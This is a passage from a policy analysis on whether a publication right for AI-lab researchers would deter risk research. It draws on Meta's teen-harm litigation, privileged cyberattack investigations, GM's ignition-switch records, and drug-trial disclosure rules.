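According to the filings, Project Mercury took place in 2020, a year before Haugen's leak, so it can't have been a response to the leak. If the plaintiffs are right, Meta was willing to abandon an awkward line of research while it could still expect to keep the results private. If a lab cancelled studies under a publication right, it might have cancelled some of them without one too.

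### What the research cost Meta in court

When state attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, they used the leaked research as evidence that the company had known about the harm. Their announcement, which New Santa Ana reproduced, cited internal studies that Meta had kept private until a whistleblower leaked them. Besides causing bad press, the leak gave the states reason to think that discovery would turn up more evidence.

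New Mexico's case was the first to reach a jury. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook. They found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden information about the sexual exploitation of children on both platforms. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that in August the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to reduce addictive features and improve its age checks. Meta said it would appeal and that it had been open about how hard it is to find and remove harmful content.

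The total of $942 million was less than six days' profit for a company that made about $60 billion in 2025, and its share price barely moved. (In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a far larger sum, $25 billion, but Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) concerns a different case, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook.)

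Also in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming her mental health. Her lawyers had shown the jury internal research, including a study called Project MYST, which found that parental supervision did little to curb teenagers' compulsive use. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

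The largest case over harm to young users ended without a verdict. The first four states went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general from states and territories. The judge entered the settlement the same day, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

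It is hard to say how much of this money Meta owes because of its research. The states also accused it of illegally collecting data about children under 13, which they could try to prove without any study of mental health. Some of their evidence came from ordinary business records. Jurors heard about one document which said that young users "are the best ones" and another which described teenagers as "hooked" (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). The states also questioned Mosseri about a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break from Instagram, and accused him of promoting it in public when very few teenagers used it (Ruwitch, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026).

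Any company that counts how many people use a feature has such figures, so Meta would still have faced the documents about hooked teenagers even if it had disbanded every team that studied harm.

Research did matter, however. Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta, testified that its internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company publicly admitted. A study like that is more damaging than a careless message because it shows how common the harm was and that the company had measured it.

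The New Mexico case was about deception, so the jury had to compare what Meta knew with what it told the public. The state argued that disclosing the harms would have corrected Meta's claims that its platforms were safe. A company can avoid that kind of liability by publishing what it finds, or at least by not calling its product safe when its own research suggests otherwise. It can also make itself harder to sue by never finding out. A publication right makes it much harder to know about a harm and conceal it, which is what the jury punished Meta for, but the company could still choose ignorance. (The Los Angeles jury was deciding whether the platforms had harmed someone, and honest publication would have been less of a defence there.)

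The settlement leaves that choice open too. It bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features and gives an independent auditor access to the company's staff, data and internal documents. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta complies with the settlement. The states will apparently have to treat the audit reports as confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix. The summary of the terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists no duty to study harm and no right for researchers to publish.

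### The studies Meta had agreed not to block

Before the leak, Meta had already tried something close to a publication right. In 2020 it partnered with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during that year's US presidential election. Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers, who designed the studies with Meta's own. Neither Meta nor its researchers could restrict the findings, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

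The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta paid $20 million towards the project. The magazine found Meta's openness surprising, since the company had earlier given researchers little usable data and disabled the accounts of some who tried to collect their own.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, users saw posts in chronological order instead of Meta's algorithmic order. Other experiments removed reshared posts or showed people less from politically like-minded sources. Over about three months, these changes had little or no measurable effect on political polarisation.

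These results were fairly favourable to Meta, and Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, said they added to the evidence that key features of Meta's platforms don't cause harmful polarisation on their own. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* calls that argument misleading and contrasts it with a more careful statement by Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, who said only that some proposed remedies might be less promising than people had hoped. Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, also objected to Meta's spin. The agreement protected the papers but couldn't stop Meta from promoting its own interpretation of them to the public.

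Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an independent observer inside the project. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't think other companies and universities should copy it. Meta's staff handled the raw data and understood the company's systems far better than the academics did. Outsiders can't ask to study data they don't know a company has. An AI lab's own researchers would have less trouble with this because they know its systems, but they would still need the lab's permission to start a study.

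The partnership had also paid some people to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the election, and in 2025 the researchers reported a result that was less comfortable for Meta. People who left Facebook for six weeks were happier, less depressed and less anxious than people who left for only one, though the difference was small, at 0.06 standard deviations. For Instagram it was 0.04.

Meta studied roughly the same question in Project Mercury that same year. It could stop Project Mercury and keep the results private, and according to the plaintiffs it did both. It had given up the power to block the election studies, and their result was published. The two projects differed in length and method, and two studies can't establish a pattern. But Meta's promise, made before anyone knew the results, does seem to have led to the publication of a finding it might otherwise have kept private.

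Meta also made that promise voluntarily, for a limited set of studies that its own researchers had helped design. Its managers could judge in advance how bad the results might be. A general publication right would cover studies that nobody has thought of yet, so the managers would be accepting a risk they couldn't estimate.

Meta doesn't appear to have repeated the experiments for the 2024 election. That year it started a smaller programme with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, to share Instagram data with outside researchers who study wellbeing. Reviewers in that programme accept studies based on the question and the method, before there are any results. So Meta still allowed independent publication after the leak, but the newer programme gives outsiders data about Instagram users without letting them experiment on the platform. Nobody outside the company knows whether the leak made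 Meta more cautious or Meta simply decided that the election project cost too much for what it got.

### Hidden research and abandoned research

Project Mercury is the only one of these studies that Meta is known to have stopped. In the other cases, researchers did the work, and the disputes are about who could see it, how they worded it or whether they kept the records. That fits the idea that companies would rather hide a finding than not have it, since a hidden finding can still help them fix the product.

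But hidden research is much easier to discover than research that never happened. A whistleblower can describe a study she ran and produce the slides, and a court can order a company to hand over a report. A study that nobody proposed leaves no such evidence, so the record at Meta probably makes abandoned research look rarer than it was.

Meta's choice in 2021 may also be a poor guide to what a company would do under a publication right. Centralising was a response to leaks that disrupted research fairly little, because the company could keep studying sensitive topics while fewer people saw the results. It would achieve much less against a publication right, since the researchers in the central team would be the people entitled to publish. A company would then have more reason to consider the ideas that Meta's executives passed over, such as studying fewer topics or hiring outside firms whose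 staff the right might not cover.

However, Meta probably suffered more harm than ordinary publication would have caused. The Journal's story was damaging partly because the company had kept the research to itself, and the New Mexico jury punished it for concealment. If Instagram's researchers had published the survey of teenage girls, explaining its limits and what the company planned to change, journalists would still have written about it and lawyers would still have quoted it, but nobody could have accused Meta of hiding it.

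## How do companies keep risk findings out of court?

After the leak, Meta's lawyers reportedly suggested that researchers either involve a lawyer or describe their findings more vaguely. Companies in other industries had done both for years. A company that wants to learn about a risk without giving evidence to people who may sue it can write less down, or it can involve lawyers in the work so that courts can't easily obtain it. The most detailed evidence on both practices comes from companies that suffered cyberattacks.

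### Investigating a cyberattack

After an attack, a company needs to find out how the hackers got in, and the investigation may show that the company was careless. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how the fear of lawsuits affects these investigations. It draws on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, held from 2020 to 2022. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance business and 5 others, according to a companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). Interviews can't show exactly how common a practice is, but these included lawyers from 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two of the insurers in the study, so they cover much of this work in the United States.

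An insured company that discovers an attack usually calls its insurer's hotline, and a law firm often answers. The lawyers then arrange for a technical firm to investigate, typically under a contract stating that the investigation is meant to help the lawyers give legal advice. The wording matters because privilege can extend to consultants who work for lawyers. One lawyer now tells clients to pay the investigators from the legal budget instead of the IT budget.

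Some lawyers also prefer investigators who have never worked for the client, because a court may treat an existing supplier's report as ordinary business. New investigators must learn how the network is built while the hackers may still be inside it. If the company keeps its usual supplier, the lawyers often end the old contract and write a new one for the investigation.

Most of the lawyers restricted strategic discussions to a small group of decision makers. Employees who understood the systems best might join a call, answer a question, then have to leave. Investigators could usually send simple technical requests straight to the client, but lawyers wanted to be present when investigators discussed what the company had done wrong.

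None of the 23 lawyers in the main round of interviews always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. When investigators did write one, the lawyers usually helped shape it. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a server was vulnerable.

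Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations, which is reasonable under negligence law. One explained that investigators might suggest nine improvements and the client might make only three. If a later attack succeeded because one of the other six was missing, the list would help prove that the client had ignored a warning.

Investigators' first guesses are often wrong, which gave the lawyers a better reason to discourage early written conclusions. In one case, hackers had compromised the IT director's computer, and the client's chief executive immediately concluded that they had got in through it. Timestamps later showed that the attack had begun earlier. An email repeating the first theory could still have turned up in a lawsuit.

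But the lawyers didn't discourage all reports equally, so companies tend to keep the best records of the incidents they can learn least from. Several lawyers were less likely to request a report if the client's security was very poor or a lawsuit seemed likely. One said he would commission a full report when the hackers had taken no personal information and nobody had suffered, because then there was no risk in writing it.

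### What the Capital One ruling changed

In 2019 Capital One, an American bank, discovered that a hacker had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. The next day it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant wrote a report on how the attack happened, which defences failed and what the bank should fix. The lawyers received the report first and passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some of its technical staff.

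When customers sued, the bank argued that privilege covered the report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia disagreed and ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank hadn't shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of a lawsuit. The judge also noted that Mandiant had been working for the bank before the attack and that many people at the bank had received the report.

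Under this reasoning, a more useful report is harder for a company to keep out of court. Engineers need a report that explains what to fix, and the people who will fix the problems need to read it. But recommendations and wide circulation both make a report look less like legal advice.

The lawyers responded by making their arrangements stricter and asking for fewer reports. One estimated that clients received a written report in about 75% of his cases before the ruling and in fewer than 25% afterwards. Another said he hadn't received a report since. An investigator thought lawyers now asked for formal reports in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer explained that plaintiffs will fight hard to obtain a report, so it is much easier to tell them "I'm sorry, we don't have one".

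The ruling allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because lawyers doing the same kind of work suddenly faced a higher risk of disclosure. They continued the investigations, because a company has to get the hackers out, but stopped asking for a record. The percentages are interviewees' recollections, though, and lower fees may explain part of the change. Woods and colleagues found that insurers typically pushed investigators' fees about 30% below the usual price, which may leave less time for writing.

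Target, a retailer that hackers attacked in 2013, had separated its legal and technical work another way, by running two investigations. The payment card industry required one, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could see it. The other was for Target's lawyers, and a court let the company keep it private. None of the lawyers interviewed recommended this approach, mainly because two investigations cost too much.

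### What the companies failed to learn

Investigators complained that clients couldn't act on advice that wasn't written down. One said he wasn't going to read out 7,000 network addresses over the phone, and that the person listening might not work there much longer. Others said IT managers used written reports to persuade their bosses to pay for better security, but that this rarely worked when the findings stayed with the lawyers. Requests for information also moved slowly through the lawyers, and some digital evidence could disappear in the meantime.

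Outsiders learned even less. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims, so it had little evidence about which precautions prevent attacks. One regulator still asked for reports, but half-heartedly, because there usually weren't any. Regulators with more power learned more. A state insurance regulator could threaten to revoke a company's licence, and usually got answers about attacks on the insurers it supervised.

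Most of the lawyers didn't believe that clients were less likely to follow spoken advice. Some dismissed written recommendations as boilerplate, or as a sales pitch for the investigators' other services. Lawyers and investigators both have a commercial interest. Woods and colleagues were cautious about the effect on security, partly because people tend not to blame their own profession, and suggest measuring outcomes such as how long a company takes to contain an attack. Still, nearly everyone interviewed, including the lawyers, accepted that having no written record could cause problems later.

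The companies may have accepted these drawbacks for little benefit. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers exaggerate the value of secrecy, and they suggest that law firms specialising in cyberattacks have a commercial reason to do so, since privilege makes them indispensable. (They propose a separate legal protection for these investigations, combined with a duty to disclose specific facts.) An AI lab's managers would also take legal advice before approving a sensitive study, so their lawyers' fears might lead them to avoid research even if the chance of a damaging lawsuit was low.

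### Testing before anything goes wrong

A company that has been attacked has little choice but to investigate. AI risk research is more like the security tests that companies run before an attack, such as hiring people to try to break into their systems. Companies can often skip these tests, and courts rarely let them keep the results private.

Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought the risk of disclosure seldom led companies to cut back on these tests, because the tests' value to a company outweighed the harm the documents could do. One lawyer thought a test was very unlikely to identify the same weakness that hackers later used. Some interviewees still worried that the lack of privilege deterred certain clients from testing, or made the testers less candid.

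Fear of lawsuits mainly affected the wording of reports. Lawyers toned down alarming language and objected to reports that marked every problem in red. After one test with terrible results, a lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a company will stop looking for problems whenever outsiders might see the results. But a cyberattack can shut down a company's own systems or force it to pay a ransom, so the company has a selfish reason to test its security. A researcher studying whether a chatbot makes people dependent has less to offer her manager, because her study would mainly protect users, and a fix might reduce the time they spend with the product. Her manager might drop the study in circumstances where the company would keep testing its security.

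### Meetings without notes

General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million small cars in 2014 because of a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. More than a dozen people had died, and some employees had known about problems with the switch for over a decade.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to recall cars with faulty ignition switches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*, his team conducted more than 350 interviews and went through over 41 million documents. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) has "Privileged and Confidential" on its cover, but it was still made public.

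Some GM employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, according to a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014). His team never found an order banning notes. The habit seems to have come from what employees thought the lawyers wanted, so a formal policy in favour of good records might not have changed it.

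GM also told employees which words to avoid. NHTSA (2014), the US car safety regulator, said GM's training materials had discouraged terms such as "defect" and "dangerous". Fox Business' *GM to engineers* describes slides from 2008 that listed dozens of expressions to avoid, including "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus". Engineers can describe a faulty switch without those last two expressions, but they need the word "defect".

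In the slides, GM also told employees to imagine their words in a major newspaper or on television. The company was therefore worried about the public as well as plaintiffs and regulators, which makes its case a closer parallel to a publication right than the cyberattack investigations are.

It is harder to show that these habits delayed the recall. The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that GM's engineers saw the stalling as a "customer convenience" issue, not a safety problem. They had held that view since soon after the car went on sale, years before the 2008 slides, so the slides can't have caused it. At most, the slides may have discouraged people from correcting it.

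Poor records hid important facts. Valukas found that the switch had passed through so many committees that he couldn't identify who had made the decisions, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. In 2006 an engineer approved a redesigned switch without giving it a new part number, so others couldn't easily see that older and newer cars had different switches. He later said he didn't remember ordering the change, and nothing suggests that he was worried about lawyers.

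The redesign came to light because a family sued after a young woman died in one of the cars. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the subcommittee's chairman said that the family's investigator simply took two switches apart and compared them, which GM had not done in more than seven years of investigation.

Better notes might not have solved the problem either. A 2007 police report had suggested a link between the ignition and the airbags. GM had a copy, but the engineers and lawyers working on the airbag cases didn't learn about it until shortly before Valukas finished his inquiry, according to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014).

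Valukas blamed incompetence and neglect and found no cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused him of leaving out evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect, and said his report amounted to a defence of the company. GM admitted in a settlement with NHTSA that it had broken the law by failing to report the defect. Whichever account is right, the missing notes were one of many problems, and they probably did more to obscure who was responsible than to hide the defect itself.

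### Google's deleted chats

GM's employees avoided making notes, while Google let many of its employees' chat messages be deleted. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store. In 2023 James Donato, the federal judge in that case, found that Google's internal chat system erased many messages after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them. Google left that choice to employees even after it had a legal duty to preserve evidence. Donato concluded that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the lawsuit, and he allowed the jury to assume that they would have hurt Google's case.

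Another federal judge, Amit Mehta, heard the US government's case about Google's dominance in online search. In his 2024 ruling, he wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail, and that it had trained employees not to create bad evidence. He didn't penalise Google for the missing chats, because he had already found that it broke competition law and a penalty wouldn't have changed that finding.

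These chats were about competition, so the rulings don't show that Google hid research on the safety of its products. A court can punish a company for destroying messages it had a duty to keep, but it generally can't punish employees for talking without taking notes, or an investigator for never writing a report. Penalties for deletion could therefore encourage a company to write less in the first place.

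### Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne

The American cigarette maker Philip Morris moved its research abroad by buying INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, Germany, at the start of the 1970s. Philip Morris's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, had recommended the laboratory in 1970 as a place to do things the company was reluctant to do in the United States.

In their 2005 Lancet paper, *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth?*, Pascal Diethelm, Jean-Charles Rielle and Martin McKee reconstructed the arrangement from internal documents. The laboratory reported to Philip Morris's American headquarters indirectly, through a Swedish professor who acted as coordinator, summarised its work and passed on the results. Some senior executives knew about this, but many people in the company did not. A handwritten note attributed to Thomas Osdene, another research manager, proposed keeping documents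 in Cologne and sending important letters to his home, where he would act on them and then destroy them.

INBIFO published only a small part of its research. Its unpublished reports included evidence that sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette, is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Bystanders breathe mostly sidestream smoke, and the tobacco industry denied that it harmed them. Much of what the laboratory did publish helped the industry, including papers that cast doubt on the methods other scientists used to study passive smoking.

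Philip Morris still learned of the danger to bystanders because the research continued in Cologne. But bystanders gained little while the industry kept denying it, and the company had a strong commercial reason not to act on what it knew.

### The cases that outsiders never see

These cases became public in unusual ways. GM's came out because people died and a family persisted, Google's because its opponents in court noticed messages were missing, and Philip Morris's because decades of litigation forced tobacco companies to release their files. There would be no scandal to study if a company's employees took no notes and nobody sued, or if they wrote everything down and fixed the fault in time. Famous cases therefore show which methods companies have used, but not how often they use them or how often they succeed.

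The interviews about cyberattacks are less affected by this problem, because the researchers looked for people who did the work, whether or not their cases had become notorious. But people could decline to take part, and those with the most to hide had good reason to decline.

### How much would a publication right add?

In most of these cases, the company was worried about plaintiffs or regulators. A publication right would make findings available to everyone, including plaintiffs, and remove some of a company's usual defences. Sending a study through the legal department may keep the documents out of court, but the researcher still knows the result. As Schwarcz and colleagues note, privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. A lab might still argue that the researcher was working for its lawyers and had to keep quiet. If that argument overrode the publication right, a lab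 that already sent studies through its lawyers to avoid discovery could block publication the same way, at almost no extra cost.

Recording less would be effective against a publication right, but the lab would lose more than companies do when they use it to keep findings out of court. A GM engineer who took no notes at a meeting can still testify about what he remembers, but a researcher can't publish a six-month study of several thousand chatbot users from memory. To stop her from publishing, the lab would have to prevent her from collecting or keeping the data, and then the lab wouldn't learn the result either. Companies that did without a final report still heard what the investigators had found.

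Discovery can expose rough notes, mistaken first theories and jokes between colleagues. A researcher with a right to publish would choose what to include in her paper and could explain her study's weaknesses, so lawyers would have less reason to worry about the paper than about the emails behind it. But a paper can prompt a lawsuit, and plaintiffs can use it to work out which emails to request, so colleagues who never intended to publish might take fewer notes.

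How many more studies a publication right would discourage depends on how likely the findings were to become public anyway. In the earlier numerical example, a company that couldn't use the result to fix its product dropped a study once the chance of bad news becoming public passed about 43%. Suppose nobody has sued over a particular harm and that chance is only 5%. If researchers publish half of the bad results that would otherwise stay private, the right raises the chance to 52.5%, and the company drops a study it would have run. If the company is already in court over the same harm and the chance is 60%, the right raises it to 80%, but the company would have dropped the study without it.

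On these made-up figures, the right discourages more research where the threat of lawsuits is weak. The threat is probably weak for much of the exploratory research on new AI risks, since nobody can sue over a harm that hasn't happened yet or that nobody has noticed. The right would have less effect on studies of harms already in court, because the lab's lawyers would discourage those anyway. The security tests suggest that exploratory studies can still go ahead if the lab expects the results to protect its own business.

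## What happened when drug and chemical companies had to reveal test results?

The closest precedents for a publication right come from medicine, where universities and journals set out to protect researchers' freedom to publish, and governments later made companies report the results of drug trials. These measures were deliberate, whereas lawsuits and leaks expose findings more or less by accident. There is enough data on drug trials to check whether companies did less research afterwards.

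### Two disputed drug studies

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, the leading thyroid pill in the United States, paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three rival products. The company hoped she would show that Synthroid was better. By 1990 she had found that the four products were equivalent and that most patients could switch between them. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent, and Boots, which by then owned the drug, attacked her methods. In early 1995 she withdrew her paper from the medical journal JAMA shortly before it was due to appear, because Boots was threatening to sue and the university wouldn't defend her. The paper came out in 1997, after the Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of suppressed trials, attributes the seven-year delay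 to Boots.

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from people who need regular transfusions. The drug company Apotex helped pay for the trials. In 1996 she concluded that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients and prepared to warn them. Apotex ended the Toronto trials that May and threatened legal action if she disclosed the risk. She told her patients anyway, and in 1998 she published her results, which by then included signs of liver damage.

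Apotex said she had misread the data. Some specialists also disagreed with her, and regulators approved the drug in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011. She may have been wrong about how dangerous it was, but her patients still had a strong claim to hear about a possible risk from their doctor.

Both disputes became famous as arguments for a right to publish, but they also lend some support to the worry that such a right discourages companies from studying risks. No regulator had asked for Dong's study, so the manufacturer might not have hired her if it had known in 1987 that she could publish whatever she found. Apotex stopped its Toronto trials when it was about to lose control of the findings, although its scientific disagreement with Olivieri could also explain why.

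### What universities and journals demanded

After the Olivieri dispute, the University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals banned contract clauses that let sponsors suppress or censor results, according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. Most research universities in Canada and the United States now have written policies that come close to a publication right. Under these policies, a sponsor can delay a paper only for a limited time, usually under six months, to remove its own confidential information and apply for patents.

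In September 2001 members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, said they would not publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The editors could also ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data and had controlled the decision to publish.

The policy gave researchers no right they could enforce in court. A sponsor that wanted to withhold a bad result didn't need a journal, so the editors' threat could only work before the result was known, on a company that hoped for a good result and wanted a prestigious journal to publish it.

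Contracts were slow to change. Between November 2001 and January 2002, researchers from Duke University questioned 108 of the 122 US medical schools about their agreements for trials run at several sites. At the median school, only 1% of these agreements guaranteed that the final report's authors could see all the data, according to Duke Health. The median was 50% among schools that coordinated such trials.

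Michelle Mello and her colleagues surveyed the schools again in 2004 and published the results in 2005. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* reports that about 85% of the 107 schools that took part said they would refuse a contract that let the sponsor revise papers or decide whether to publish. In the same survey, 93% said they would refuse to let the sponsor block negative results, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*.

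The schools were more willing to allow other kinds of sponsor influence. Half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analysis. After the trial ended, 41% would let the sponsor stop researchers from sharing the data with anyone else. In the year before the survey, 17% of the schools had a dispute with a sponsor over access to or control of data. At some schools, a researcher could have a firm right to publish and still depend on the company for the analysis.

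Mello's team asked administrators what they would sign, which may differ from what they actually signed. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* examined the protocols of industry trials and found that in 86% of them the sponsor kept the right to reject or at least review a publication. That figure combines the right to veto with the right only to review, so it doesn't show that most sponsors had a veto.

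Researchers also held back results themselves. In a 1990s survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, 20% had delayed a publication by more than six months, and 28% of those (about one in 18 of all the scientists) had done so partly to slow the spread of "undesired results". The question covered both pressure from sponsors and the scientists' own reluctance, and a right to publish would help only with the pressure.

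### The move to contract research firms

While universities were strengthening these rights, drug companies were taking their trials elsewhere. University medical centres received about 80% of the money that companies spent on clinical trials in 1991 and 40% in 1998, according to Thomas Bodenheimer's *Uneasy Alliance* (2000). *United States Private-Sector Physicians and Pharmaceutical Contract Research* (Fisher and Kalbaugh, 2012) cites estimates from 2005 that doctors outside universities conducted more than 70% of US trials. Many of these doctors worked through contract research organisations, companies that run trials for a fee.

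The universities' share had already halved by 1998, before Toronto's ban and three years before the editors' policy. Those reforms can't have started the move away from universities, though they may have prolonged it. The move is therefore weak evidence that companies relocate research to avoid disclosure.

Cost and speed explain the early years better. A company can't sell a new drug until the trials are finished, and Bodenheimer cited an estimate that each day of delay cost the manufacturer $1.3 million on average. University contract offices and ethics committees were slow, and professors had other work to do. Private doctors could often recruit patients faster and for less money. Trials were also getting larger and needed many more sites than universities could provide.

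However, it is hard to tell whether companies moved trials away from universities to control publication or to save time. Universities already expected their staff to publish, and arguing over the publication clause helped slow contracts down, so even a company that only wanted to save time had reason to prefer a doctor who never raised the subject. Comparing universities that tightened their publication rules with similar ones that didn't would give better evidence of whether stricter rules lost them trials, but nobody appears to have done this. The evidence that publication rights drove trials away is therefore weak.

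Whatever caused it, the move of trials from universities to private doctors still weakened the right to publish. By 2005 the rules that protected university researchers applied to a minority of trials. A private doctor in a large trial typically recruits patients, fills in forms and sends the data to the sponsor. He has seen only his own patients, so he couldn't write up the whole trial even if his contract allowed it.

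An AI lab could likewise divide the dependence study among contractors so that none of them saw all the results. The effect on the public would be the same even if the lab did this only to save money.

### A public register and a diabetes drug

In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), accusing it of hiding trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. The trials had failed to show that the drug worked for them, and some had suggested a higher risk of suicidal thoughts. GSK denied wrongdoing and settled that August for $2.5 million, a tiny sum for a company its size. It also agreed to post summaries of its trial results on a public website, including the unfavourable ones.

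Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, later used that website to investigate GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia. In May 2007 he and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a combined analysis of 42 trials, many of them found on GSK's register. Patients who took the drug had 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a margin of error from 3% to 98%. Most of the trials were too small to reveal such a difference on their own.

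Sales fell sharply, and in 2010 US regulators restricted the drug while European regulators suspended it. But a large trial of heart risk found no clear increase in heart attacks, and in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lifted most of its restrictions after independent experts re-examined the trial's data. A manager could find this discouraging, because GSK published its results and outsiders used them to raise an alarm that may have been wrong.

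GSK had also done its own combined analysis, which it gave to the FDA in 2006 and which pointed in the same direction as Nissen's. So the register didn't stop the company from investigating a known concern, though GSK had started most of the trials before the settlement, when it could still expect to keep the results private. But in 2012 it pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to report some safety data on Avandia to the FDA.

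The alarm also led to new research. In December 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not greatly increase the risk of heart disease. Companies ran large trials to comply, and some of these found that the new drugs protected the heart. Publication can therefore lead to more research if it prompts a regulator to require it. This is only one drug, though, and we can tell little from it about how many optional studies GSK would otherwise have run.

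### Whether reporting rules reduced the number of trials

A 2007 US law provides a broader test, because it required companies to post detailed results of many clinical trials on a public website, whether the trials succeeded or failed. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, followed 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. After the law, the chance that a company would suspend a project in a given year rose by 4.7 percentage points, allowing for differences between the projects and the companies. Over the whole period, companies suspended an average of 11% of projects a year.

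Hsu and colleagues compared diseases because the 2007 law took effect at about the same time as the financial crisis began, so a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate their effects. Many details of university trials were already public, since the journal editors had started requiring trial registration in 2004. The law should therefore have changed more for diseases where companies ran most of the trials than for diseases that universities studied a lot.

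They found that when the companies' share of the trials was 20 percentage points higher, the suspension rate rose by about half a percentage point more after the law, and companies started 6.5% fewer new projects. These effects are small, but the method gives better evidence of causation than anything in the dispute over contract research.

Hsu and colleagues conclude, however, that companies were reading about each other's failures and dropping projects that would probably fail too, so the drop in research doesn't seem to be avoidance. Before the law, a company was less likely to drop a project when rivals suspended similar ones, presumably because it saw an opening in the market. Afterwards, it became more likely to follow them. The effect came mainly from companies with weak records of moving drugs through trials, and it was strongest when successful rivals had suspended a project.

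Fewer studies can therefore be a good sign. If one AI lab published a failed attempt to reduce dependence on its chatbot, another lab could skip the same experiment. Someone who only counted studies might think the second lab was avoiding bad results.

The effect on patients was mixed. Serious side effects became less common with drugs from the companies the law affected most. But the number of active projects grew more slowly, and Hsu and colleagues estimate that matching the investment in faster-growing areas would have saved 7.6 million years of healthy life. That estimate compares groups of diseases that differ in many ways, so it is much less certain than the finding about suspended projects.

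Many companies ignored the 2007 law at first. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* identified 13,327 trials that the law probably covered and found that only 13.4% reported results within the required 12 months. Companies were less likely to report on time, or at all, when a competitor was developing a drug for the same condition, according to research by Jennifer Kao that UCLA Anderson Review describes. A company that expected no penalty for withholding results had less reason to avoid running a trial, so these early years may understate how much a well-enforced rule would discourage testing.

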